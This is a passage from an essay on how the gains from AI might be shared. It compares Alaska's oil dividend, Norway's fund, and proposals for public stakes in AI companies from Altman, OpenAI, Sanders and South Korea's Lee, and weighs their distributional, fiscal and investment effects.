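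Developers who see their pledge as an imperfect duty, which leaves them free to choose whom to help, won't be troubled by this. They can also argue that discretion does more good. Managers can move money from cash payments to malaria nets if the evidence shows that nets save more lives. A fund with fixed entitlements has to keep making the same payments even after its managers find a better use for the money. COVAX, for example, gave up equal percentages once some countries had fallen far behind in vaccine coverage.

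This is a strong argument for leaving the means open, but a weaker one for leaving the recipients open. A trial can show that nets prevent more deaths than cash does. Whether to help a laid-off accountant in Ohio or a farmer in Niger first is a moral choice that the managers can't settle with more evidence.

Discretion also lets donors direct money according to their own interests. The Standard's *Anthropic's Tom Brown plans to donate to Trump's investment accounts for kids* reports that Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, intends to give to Trump Accounts. It describes this as the latest sign of the company's effort to improve relations with the administration. Brown may also just like the programme. But $1 million would do much more for children in Niger than for children in America, so he probably didn't choose it based on evidence about who would benefit most.

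A fund could give people claims and still keep much of its flexibility. Anthropic could promise half of the Fund's yearly spending to people below a published income line and let the Fund's managers decide how to spend the other half. It could revise the line every few years, with notice, as it learned more. Anyone below the line would then know what they were owed and could object if they didn't receive it.

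## Public wealth funds and citizen dividends

Several proposals would have governments own shares in AI companies and pay citizens from the proceeds. A government can bind itself by law in ways that a company's board usually won't. Any such scheme has four parts: a source of assets, a fund that holds them, a rule for how much to pay out each year, and a list of recipients. The source mostly determines who bears the cost. The payout rule and the list of recipients determine whether the scheme follows equal shares, priority to the worse off, or need.

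### Alaska's dividend

In 1976, Alaskans voted to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties, most of them from oil, into a permanent fund. The state may invest the principal but not spend it. The fund began with $734,000 and has grown to $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). That is about $124,000 for each Alaskan.

Alaska first planned to pay adults a dividend of $50 for each year they had lived there since statehood in 1959, so a long-standing resident would have received over $1,000 and a newcomer $50. The US Supreme Court struck this plan down in 1982, in *Zobel v. Williams*, because it treated newer residents unequally. The state then paid every eligible resident, including children, the same $1,000. People generally qualify if they have lived in Alaska for a full calendar year and intend to stay, though the state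 withholds the payment from some people convicted of crimes.

From 1983 to 2015 the amount followed a formula, which Anchorage Daily News' *Myths, misconceptions and the history of the Alaska PFD formula* (2019) explains:

1. Add up the fund's net income for the last five years and take 21% of it.
2. Put half of the result into a dividend account.
3. Subtract the costs of running the programme and divide the rest by the number of eligible applicants.

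If the fund earned $25 billion over five years, the first step would give $5.25 billion and the second $2.63 billion, or about $4,375 each for 600,000 people, before costs. Justia's *2018 Alaska Statutes* (2018) excludes gains on investments the fund hasn't sold from this income.

The formula is still in state law, but the state has not followed it since 2015. Oil revenue had collapsed, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the money for dividends, which reduced the payment to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year, ruling that the legislature has to approve the dividend like any other spending. Alaskans are therefore entitled to the same payment as their neighbours, but not to any particular amount.

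| Year | Payment per person |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $1,702, including an energy rebate |
| 2025 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $1,200, including $200 of energy relief |

Alaska's 2025 dividend was $1,000, the smallest in the state's history after inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The governor had proposed about $3,900. The 2026 payment was again $1,000, plus $200 that came from high oil prices during the Iran war, as Juneau Independent (2026) reported.

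The state withdraws far more from the fund than it pays in dividends. It may withdraw up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, and Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource* puts the withdrawal for the 2026 budget year at $3.8 billion. Paying $1,000 to just over 600,000 people takes about 16% of that. The rest pays for public services, and the withdrawal now provides about two-thirds of the state's general revenue. A Senate proposal would set aside a quarter of the withdrawal for dividends, or about $1,420 per person when the Juneau Empire's *With bipartisan support, Alaska Senate panel again proposes new ‘75/25’ PFD formula* reported on it.

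#### Effects on work and poverty

The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu used Alaska's dividend to test whether unconditional payments make people work less. They compared the state with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states whose employment had closely matched Alaska's before the dividend began in 1982. In the decades afterwards, the share of people with jobs was almost the same in both, but the share working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher in Alaska, an increase of about 17%.

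Some Alaskans may therefore have cut their hours, while spending from the dividend created enough local jobs to keep employment up. The results fit this explanation, because the effect on employment was more negative in industries that sell outside the state and so gain little from local spending. The study is good evidence about payments on the scale Sanders proposes, but because a dividend of one or two thousand dollars is too small to live on, it is weak evidence about an income that would replace wages.

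Matthew Berman studied poverty among Indigenous people in rural Alaska. Census surveys miss much of the dividend, particularly the payments to children, so he added the missing amounts to families' incomes and calculated poverty rates with and without the dividend. It reduced the rate from about 28% to 22%. This assumes families would have earned the same without the dividend, which Jones and Marinescu's results make fairly plausible. He also found the effect had weakened over time.

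So a flat payment can reduce poverty considerably without an income test. It does so in Alaska because a few thousand dollars for a family of four is a large addition to a very low income, and because the state has a lot of oil money for few people. Sanders's $7 trillion fund would hold about $20,000 per person, a sixth of what Alaska's fund holds per person.

### Norway's public services

Norway also put its oil revenue into a fund, but it doesn't pay citizens a dividend. Its Government Pension Fund Global is worth about $2.2 trillion and contributes more to the public budget than oil earnings do, according to Hill and Menke in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*. Under its spending rule, the government aims to use an average of about 3% of the fund a year, which is the fund's expected return after inflation. That comes to nearly $12,000 per Norwegian, which goes into the general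 budget for hospitals, schools, pensions and other public spending.

What each person gets from that budget depends largely on their circumstances. A Norwegian with kidney failure receives far more than a healthy neighbour, so the health spending follows the needs reading fairly closely. The match is imperfect because a rich patient also gets treatment, without first having to use up her savings. Norwegian patients have no claim to a portion of the fund, but they have a legal right to necessary specialist care, and that right is more definite than an Alaskan's claim to a dividend.

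Alaska has moved in the same direction by spending most of its withdrawal on services. The change has been hard on poor families, though, because cutting everyone's dividend by $1,000 has the same effect as taxing each person $1,000. A family of four loses $4,000, which is 10% of a $40,000 income but 1% of a $400,000 income. An income tax could have paid for the same services at less cost to the poor.

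### Proposals for AI

#### Altman's American Equity Fund

In his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman proposed an American Equity Fund. Companies above a certain size would pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive equal amounts of the money and shares. The plan would bar people from selling or borrowing against their future payments, so that nobody could lose a lifetime's income in one bad deal.

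He valued American companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, and assumed that both would double in a decade. A 2.5% tax on the resulting $160 trillion would raise $4 trillion a year, or $16,000 for each of 250 million adults. He estimated a payment of about $13,500 a year, because the tax would lower the value of the assets.

This is by far the largest payment among the American proposals that give a figure, because the tax covers land and all big companies and recurs every year. Taxing so broadly also avoids the complaint that AI firms alone would have to pay for using inherited knowledge. Congress never enacted the proposal, and by 2026 Altman was suggesting something much smaller.

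#### OpenAI's public wealth fund

In its April 2026 policy paper, as quoted by Gardels, OpenAI describes a fund in which every citizen would have a stake. The fund could invest in AI companies and in the wider set of firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens "regardless of their starting wealth or access to capital". This most naturally means equal shares, but OpenAI doesn't say in the paper that the stakes would be equal, and "could" leaves open whether citizens would be paid at all.

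The paper also sets no rate. It says policymakers and AI companies should work out together how to provide the fund's first money. The Decoder reports that the paper also recommends higher capital gains taxes on top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, which would affect who ultimately pays for any public benefits.

In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory." By June 9 it had received more than 400 responses and was reviewing candidates for research grants.

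#### Sanders's half of the stock

Bernie Sanders's bill, introduced on June 18, 2026, is much more specific about where the assets would come from. It covers companies with over $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, chips and other computing infrastructure, advanced robotics, or very large AI models. Each would have to issue enough new shares for the government to own half the company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, halving the existing owners' stakes.

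According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would take effect 90 days after the bill became law. Companies that also have non-AI businesses would have the same 90 days to separate them, so that the public owned only the AI part. Separation would be extremely difficult for a company like Google, which uses AI throughout its search engine.

The payout rule is 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs. At the fund's estimated value, that is the $1,022 a year for each US resident. (The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) wrongly presents the annual payment as monthly.) But the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* doesn't guarantee anyone $1,000. Congress decides how to divide the money between direct payments and providing a "decent and dignified standard of living",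 including health care, education and housing. It could pay equal dividends one year and build hospitals the next, or approve no spending from the fund. Alaska's politicians stopped following their state's formula even though it was far more definite.

It is also unclear where the cash would come from. The bill says no distribution shall require the fund to sell shares. If it sold none, the companies would have to pay it $350 billion a year in dividends, and since the fund would own only half the stock, they would have to pay the other shareholders the same amount. The total of $700 billion is more than six times OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, though the bill would also cover profitable chip companies. The fund's managers could presumably choose to sell shares, but the public would then own less than half.

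When reporters asked Sanders what would happen if the AI companies stayed unprofitable, he answered, "We will see what happens," and added that Americans couldn't lose money on stock they hadn't bought (Munis, 2026, *Make AI work for ordinary people*). That is true, but it doesn't explain how the government would pay them.

The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

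#### A 5% federal stake

Altman told Sanders that he agreed the public should own part of the AI companies, but that he couldn't support it owning half. Reports of his alternative appeared in July 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, OpenAI would donate between 1% and 5% of its shares to start a public fund, an idea it had discussed with White House officials for over a year. Altman suggested that other leading AI companies contribute similar stakes.

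At OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation, 5% of the company is worth about $62 billion. Paying out 5% of that sum each year would give each US resident $9 a year. Hill and Menke value 5% of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together at about $800 billion, which at the same payout rate would give each resident $117 a year.

Hill and Menke describe the 5% plan as a trust that would gradually run out. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year and the price rose by 10% a year, it would collect about $1.4 trillion over a decade, enough to pay each resident an average of about $410 a year for those ten years and nothing afterward. They would prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, and they judge the plan mainly by how little it would do for the government's finances. They estimate that maintaining Social Security benefits would cost an extra $2.6 trillion by 2032.

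President Trump said in June that he would discuss with AI companies a "partnership" that would give Americans equity, but Stan (2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*) found the legal mechanism unclear. Munis cites reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use the equity for Trump Accounts, which would leave adults out.

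When Time magazine later asked Trump about the US government taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Mint's *Maybe I should do it* (2026) reported that in late November 2026 he was also considering a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia, and told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late". Neither idea had led to a deal by then.

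The US government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 it took 9.9% of the company in return for $8.9 billion, mostly in grants it had already awarded. But no American receives a dividend from that stake.

#### South Korea's 30%

In March 2025, Lee Jae-myung, then South Korea's opposition leader, imagined that the country had produced its own Nvidia. He suggested that if private investors owned 70% of such a company and all citizens shared the other 30%, people might not have to depend so heavily on taxes. Opponents called this socialism. Lee replied that the state would earn its stake by investing early, so it wouldn't be taking anything from existing owners.

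Lee gave no figure for payments. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the public's 30% stake would be worth about $5,800 per South Korean, and a 5% annual payout would give each person about $290 a year. Lee became president in June 2025, and that December his government launched a National Growth Fund of 150 trillion won (roughly $100 billion) to finance companies in industries such as chips and AI. The fund was not set up to pay every citizen a dividend.

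#### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Source of assets | Recipients | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2021 | 2.5% a year of large companies and land | Citizens over 18 | $13,500 after a decade |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Undecided | Every citizen | No figure |
| Sanders, June 2026 | Half the stock of large AI companies | Everyone in the United States | $1,022, if Congress chose cash |
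| 5% stakes, July 2026 | Donated shares in six companies | The American public | $117 at a 5% payout |
| Lee, 2025 | 30% of a future company | All South Koreans | No figure |

None of these proposals ranks recipients by income, and none includes people in other countries. Any cash payments they describe seem to be equal shares within one nation, apart from Bessent's preference for children. This may be because equal payments are easy to explain and benefit most voters, who would gain nothing from a fund that sent its money to Niger.

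### What taxes and spending do to equal shares

An equal payment can still redistribute a great deal, depending on who pays for it. Take three people with incomes of $20,000, $60,000 and $400,000, and suppose a 10% tax on all three funds an equal payment. The tax raises $48,000, so each receives $16,000:

| Income | Tax | Payment | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $2,000 | $16,000 | +$14,000 |
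| $60,000 | $6,000 | $16,000 | +$10,000 |
| $400,000 | $40,000 | $16,000 | –$24,000 |

When a flat tax funds an equal dividend, someone with income y gains t(m − y), where t is the tax rate and m is the average income, so everyone with a below-average income gains. If the tax rate rose with income, the transfer to the poorest would be larger.

Sanders's tax would fall on shareholders. The richest tenth of American households own close to 90% of the stock that households hold. If they owned the same proportion of the AI companies, they would bear about 90% of the cost to households and receive about 10% of the payments. The payments alone follow the equal-share reading, but the whole scheme moves wealth from the rich to everyone else, much as a prioritarian would want.

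A prioritarian still wouldn't choose it if money could go straight to the worst off, since the person on $60,000 in the example gains nearly as much as the one on $20,000. The effect also depends on people at the top paying a tax, and there may be no such tax when the money comes from oil or from shares that a company donates. Altman's 5% plan would cost existing shareholders something, but only a tenth as much per company as Sanders's would.

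Governments can also tax the payments. Alaska's dividend counts as income for federal tax, so someone in the 37% bracket keeps $630 of a $1,000 payment, while someone too poor to owe income tax keeps all of it.

Spending the money on services would bring a scheme closer to the needs reading. About 27 million Americans had no health insurance in 2024, and Sanders's $350 billion a year would come to nearly $13,000 for each of them. Universal schooling fits the needs reading less well, since every child gets it. The word "housing" in Sanders's bill could cover homes for people without them, which would go to those in need, or a tax credit for home buyers, which would mostly help people who can nearly afford a house already.

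### Public opinion

Poll results on sharing AI's gains depend heavily on what the question includes. In a mail survey of about 3,300 American adults in autumn 2017, Gallup and Northeastern University asked whether people supported a universal basic income as a way to help Americans who lose their jobs because of advances in AI, and 48% did. Among supporters, 80% thought companies should pay higher taxes to fund it, but only 46% were willing to pay higher taxes themselves.

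In summer 2020, Pew Research Center asked whether the federal government should provide a basic income of about $1,000 a month for all adult citizens, whether or not they work. Of those surveyed, 45% were in favour and 54% were against.

The two results are close, but people may have been agreeing to different things. Gallup's question gives lost jobs as the reason for the payments, so someone could say yes because they favour compensation, even if they have no interest in equal shares. Pew's question explicitly includes people who choose not to work. Neither question covers public ownership of AI companies or sharing with foreigners, and both surveys predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to how Americans would now vote on Sanders's bill. Gallup's follow-up questions do suggest why Sanders presents it as a tax on companies.

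### The government as owner and regulator

A government that owns AI companies has a financial reason to regulate them lightly. If a new safety rule lowered the companies' share prices by 10%, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and the yearly payment would fall by about $102 per person. Voters might then oppose a rule they would otherwise have supported.

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, he warns that it could favour companies it holds stakes in over their competitors. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) points out that the government decides which countries may buy Nvidia's chips, so as a shareholder it would profit from its own decision to allow more exports.

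Sanders intends public ownership to make the companies more cautious. An independent commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint directors, who could put worker welfare and public safety ahead of the company's financial interests. But the commission would also have to promote "financial solvency", and Congress would expect its 5% payout. Alaska's reliance on its fund shows how quickly a government can build such a payout into its budget.

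Giving the government non-voting shares would keep it from running the companies, but it would still profit when their share prices rose. Norway's fund reduces this conflict of interest by investing only abroad and in thousands of companies, so a rule that hurts one company costs the fund very little. The fund has owned a little over 1% of both Nvidia and Microsoft in recent years, so Norwegians already have a public stake in American AI.

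The federal government already has some of this conflict, because it taxes corporate profits at 21% and so gains when AI companies earn more. A 5% stake would add little to that incentive, but a 50% stake would add a great deal and would also make every voter's household income depend partly on the companies' value.

### Falling share prices

AI shares could lose much of their value. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office responds that the companies would bear the losses, not the government, but the recipients would bear them too. His bill bases each year's payment on the fund's average value over that year alone. If the fund fell by half and stayed there, the payment would drop from $1,022 to $511 within about a year.

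Averaging over five years, as Alaska does, would spread the same fall over five annual steps of about $102. Meanwhile, the fund would pay out more than 5% of its reduced value, about 9% in the first year, which would shrink it further if prices didn't recover. Even a diversified fund has trouble sustaining 5%. An Alaskan bill would gradually lower the state's limit to 4.5%, according to *Fiscal Note Analysis* (Swanson, 2026). At that rate, Sanders's fund would pay $919 per person.

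OpenAI's suggestion to invest in both AI companies and the wider economy better addresses this risk. A fund that began with donated AI shares could sell some of them over several years and buy shares in other kinds of companies. It would gain less if AI companies did very well, but families who relied on the payments would be safer.

### Weaker investment

Sanders's tax takes half of a company's existing shares, which can't deter investment the company has already made. But the tax also applies whenever the company issues more shares, so the more serious worry is that it could discourage new investment.

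Suppose the fund owns half of an AI company worth $200 billion, and the company wants to raise $20 billion for a new data centre. For each share it sells, it has to give another to the fund, so private investors still own half. If the data centre is worth what it cost, the company is now worth $220 billion and the private half $110 billion. The new investors will expect shares worth the $20 billion they paid, which leaves the original private owners with $90 billion instead of $100 billion. They break even only if the data centre is worth $40 billion.

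If the fund takes a fraction s of every new issue, a project that costs C must be worth at least C/(1 − s) before existing owners gain from selling shares to pay for it. That is twice the cost if the fund takes 50%, and about 1.05 times the cost if it takes 5%. Nearly all good projects would meet the lower threshold.

Companies could avoid the tax by borrowing, since loans don't trigger it, but heavy debt is dangerous for a business that is losing money. Start-ups might also try to keep their sales below $200 million or start abroad. Policy analysts who spoke to The Center Square expected the bill to push companies offshore. The bill has rules to stop existing American firms from escaping the tax by moving their headquarters, but these wouldn't apply to a company that had never been American.

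Defenders can reply that much of the AI companies' value is economic rent, which a government can take without losing anything useful. That may be true of some established leaders. But the bill takes the same half whether a company earns a large rent or is barely worth funding, so it would probably prevent some worthwhile investment. A tax on unusually high profits would be better targeted, though it would raise nothing from companies still losing money.

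### People outside the country

National funds leave out people abroad whose work went into AI products. Time magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text to help make ChatGPT safer. Neither they nor foreign authors whose books developers copied would receive anything from these funds, while an American who had never used a computer would get a full share.

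Kenya could tax what AI companies sell there and pay the revenue to its citizens, but those companies have few large customers in Kenya, and the country can't take shares in a company based in San Francisco.

A national fund could instead set aside part of its payout for people abroad, though Sanders's bill does not provide for this. A tenth of the bill's $350 billion annual payout would be $35 billion, and setting it aside would lower each American's payment from $1,022 to $919. That $35 billion would cover about 11% of the estimated cost of reducing extreme poverty to 1% of the world's population.
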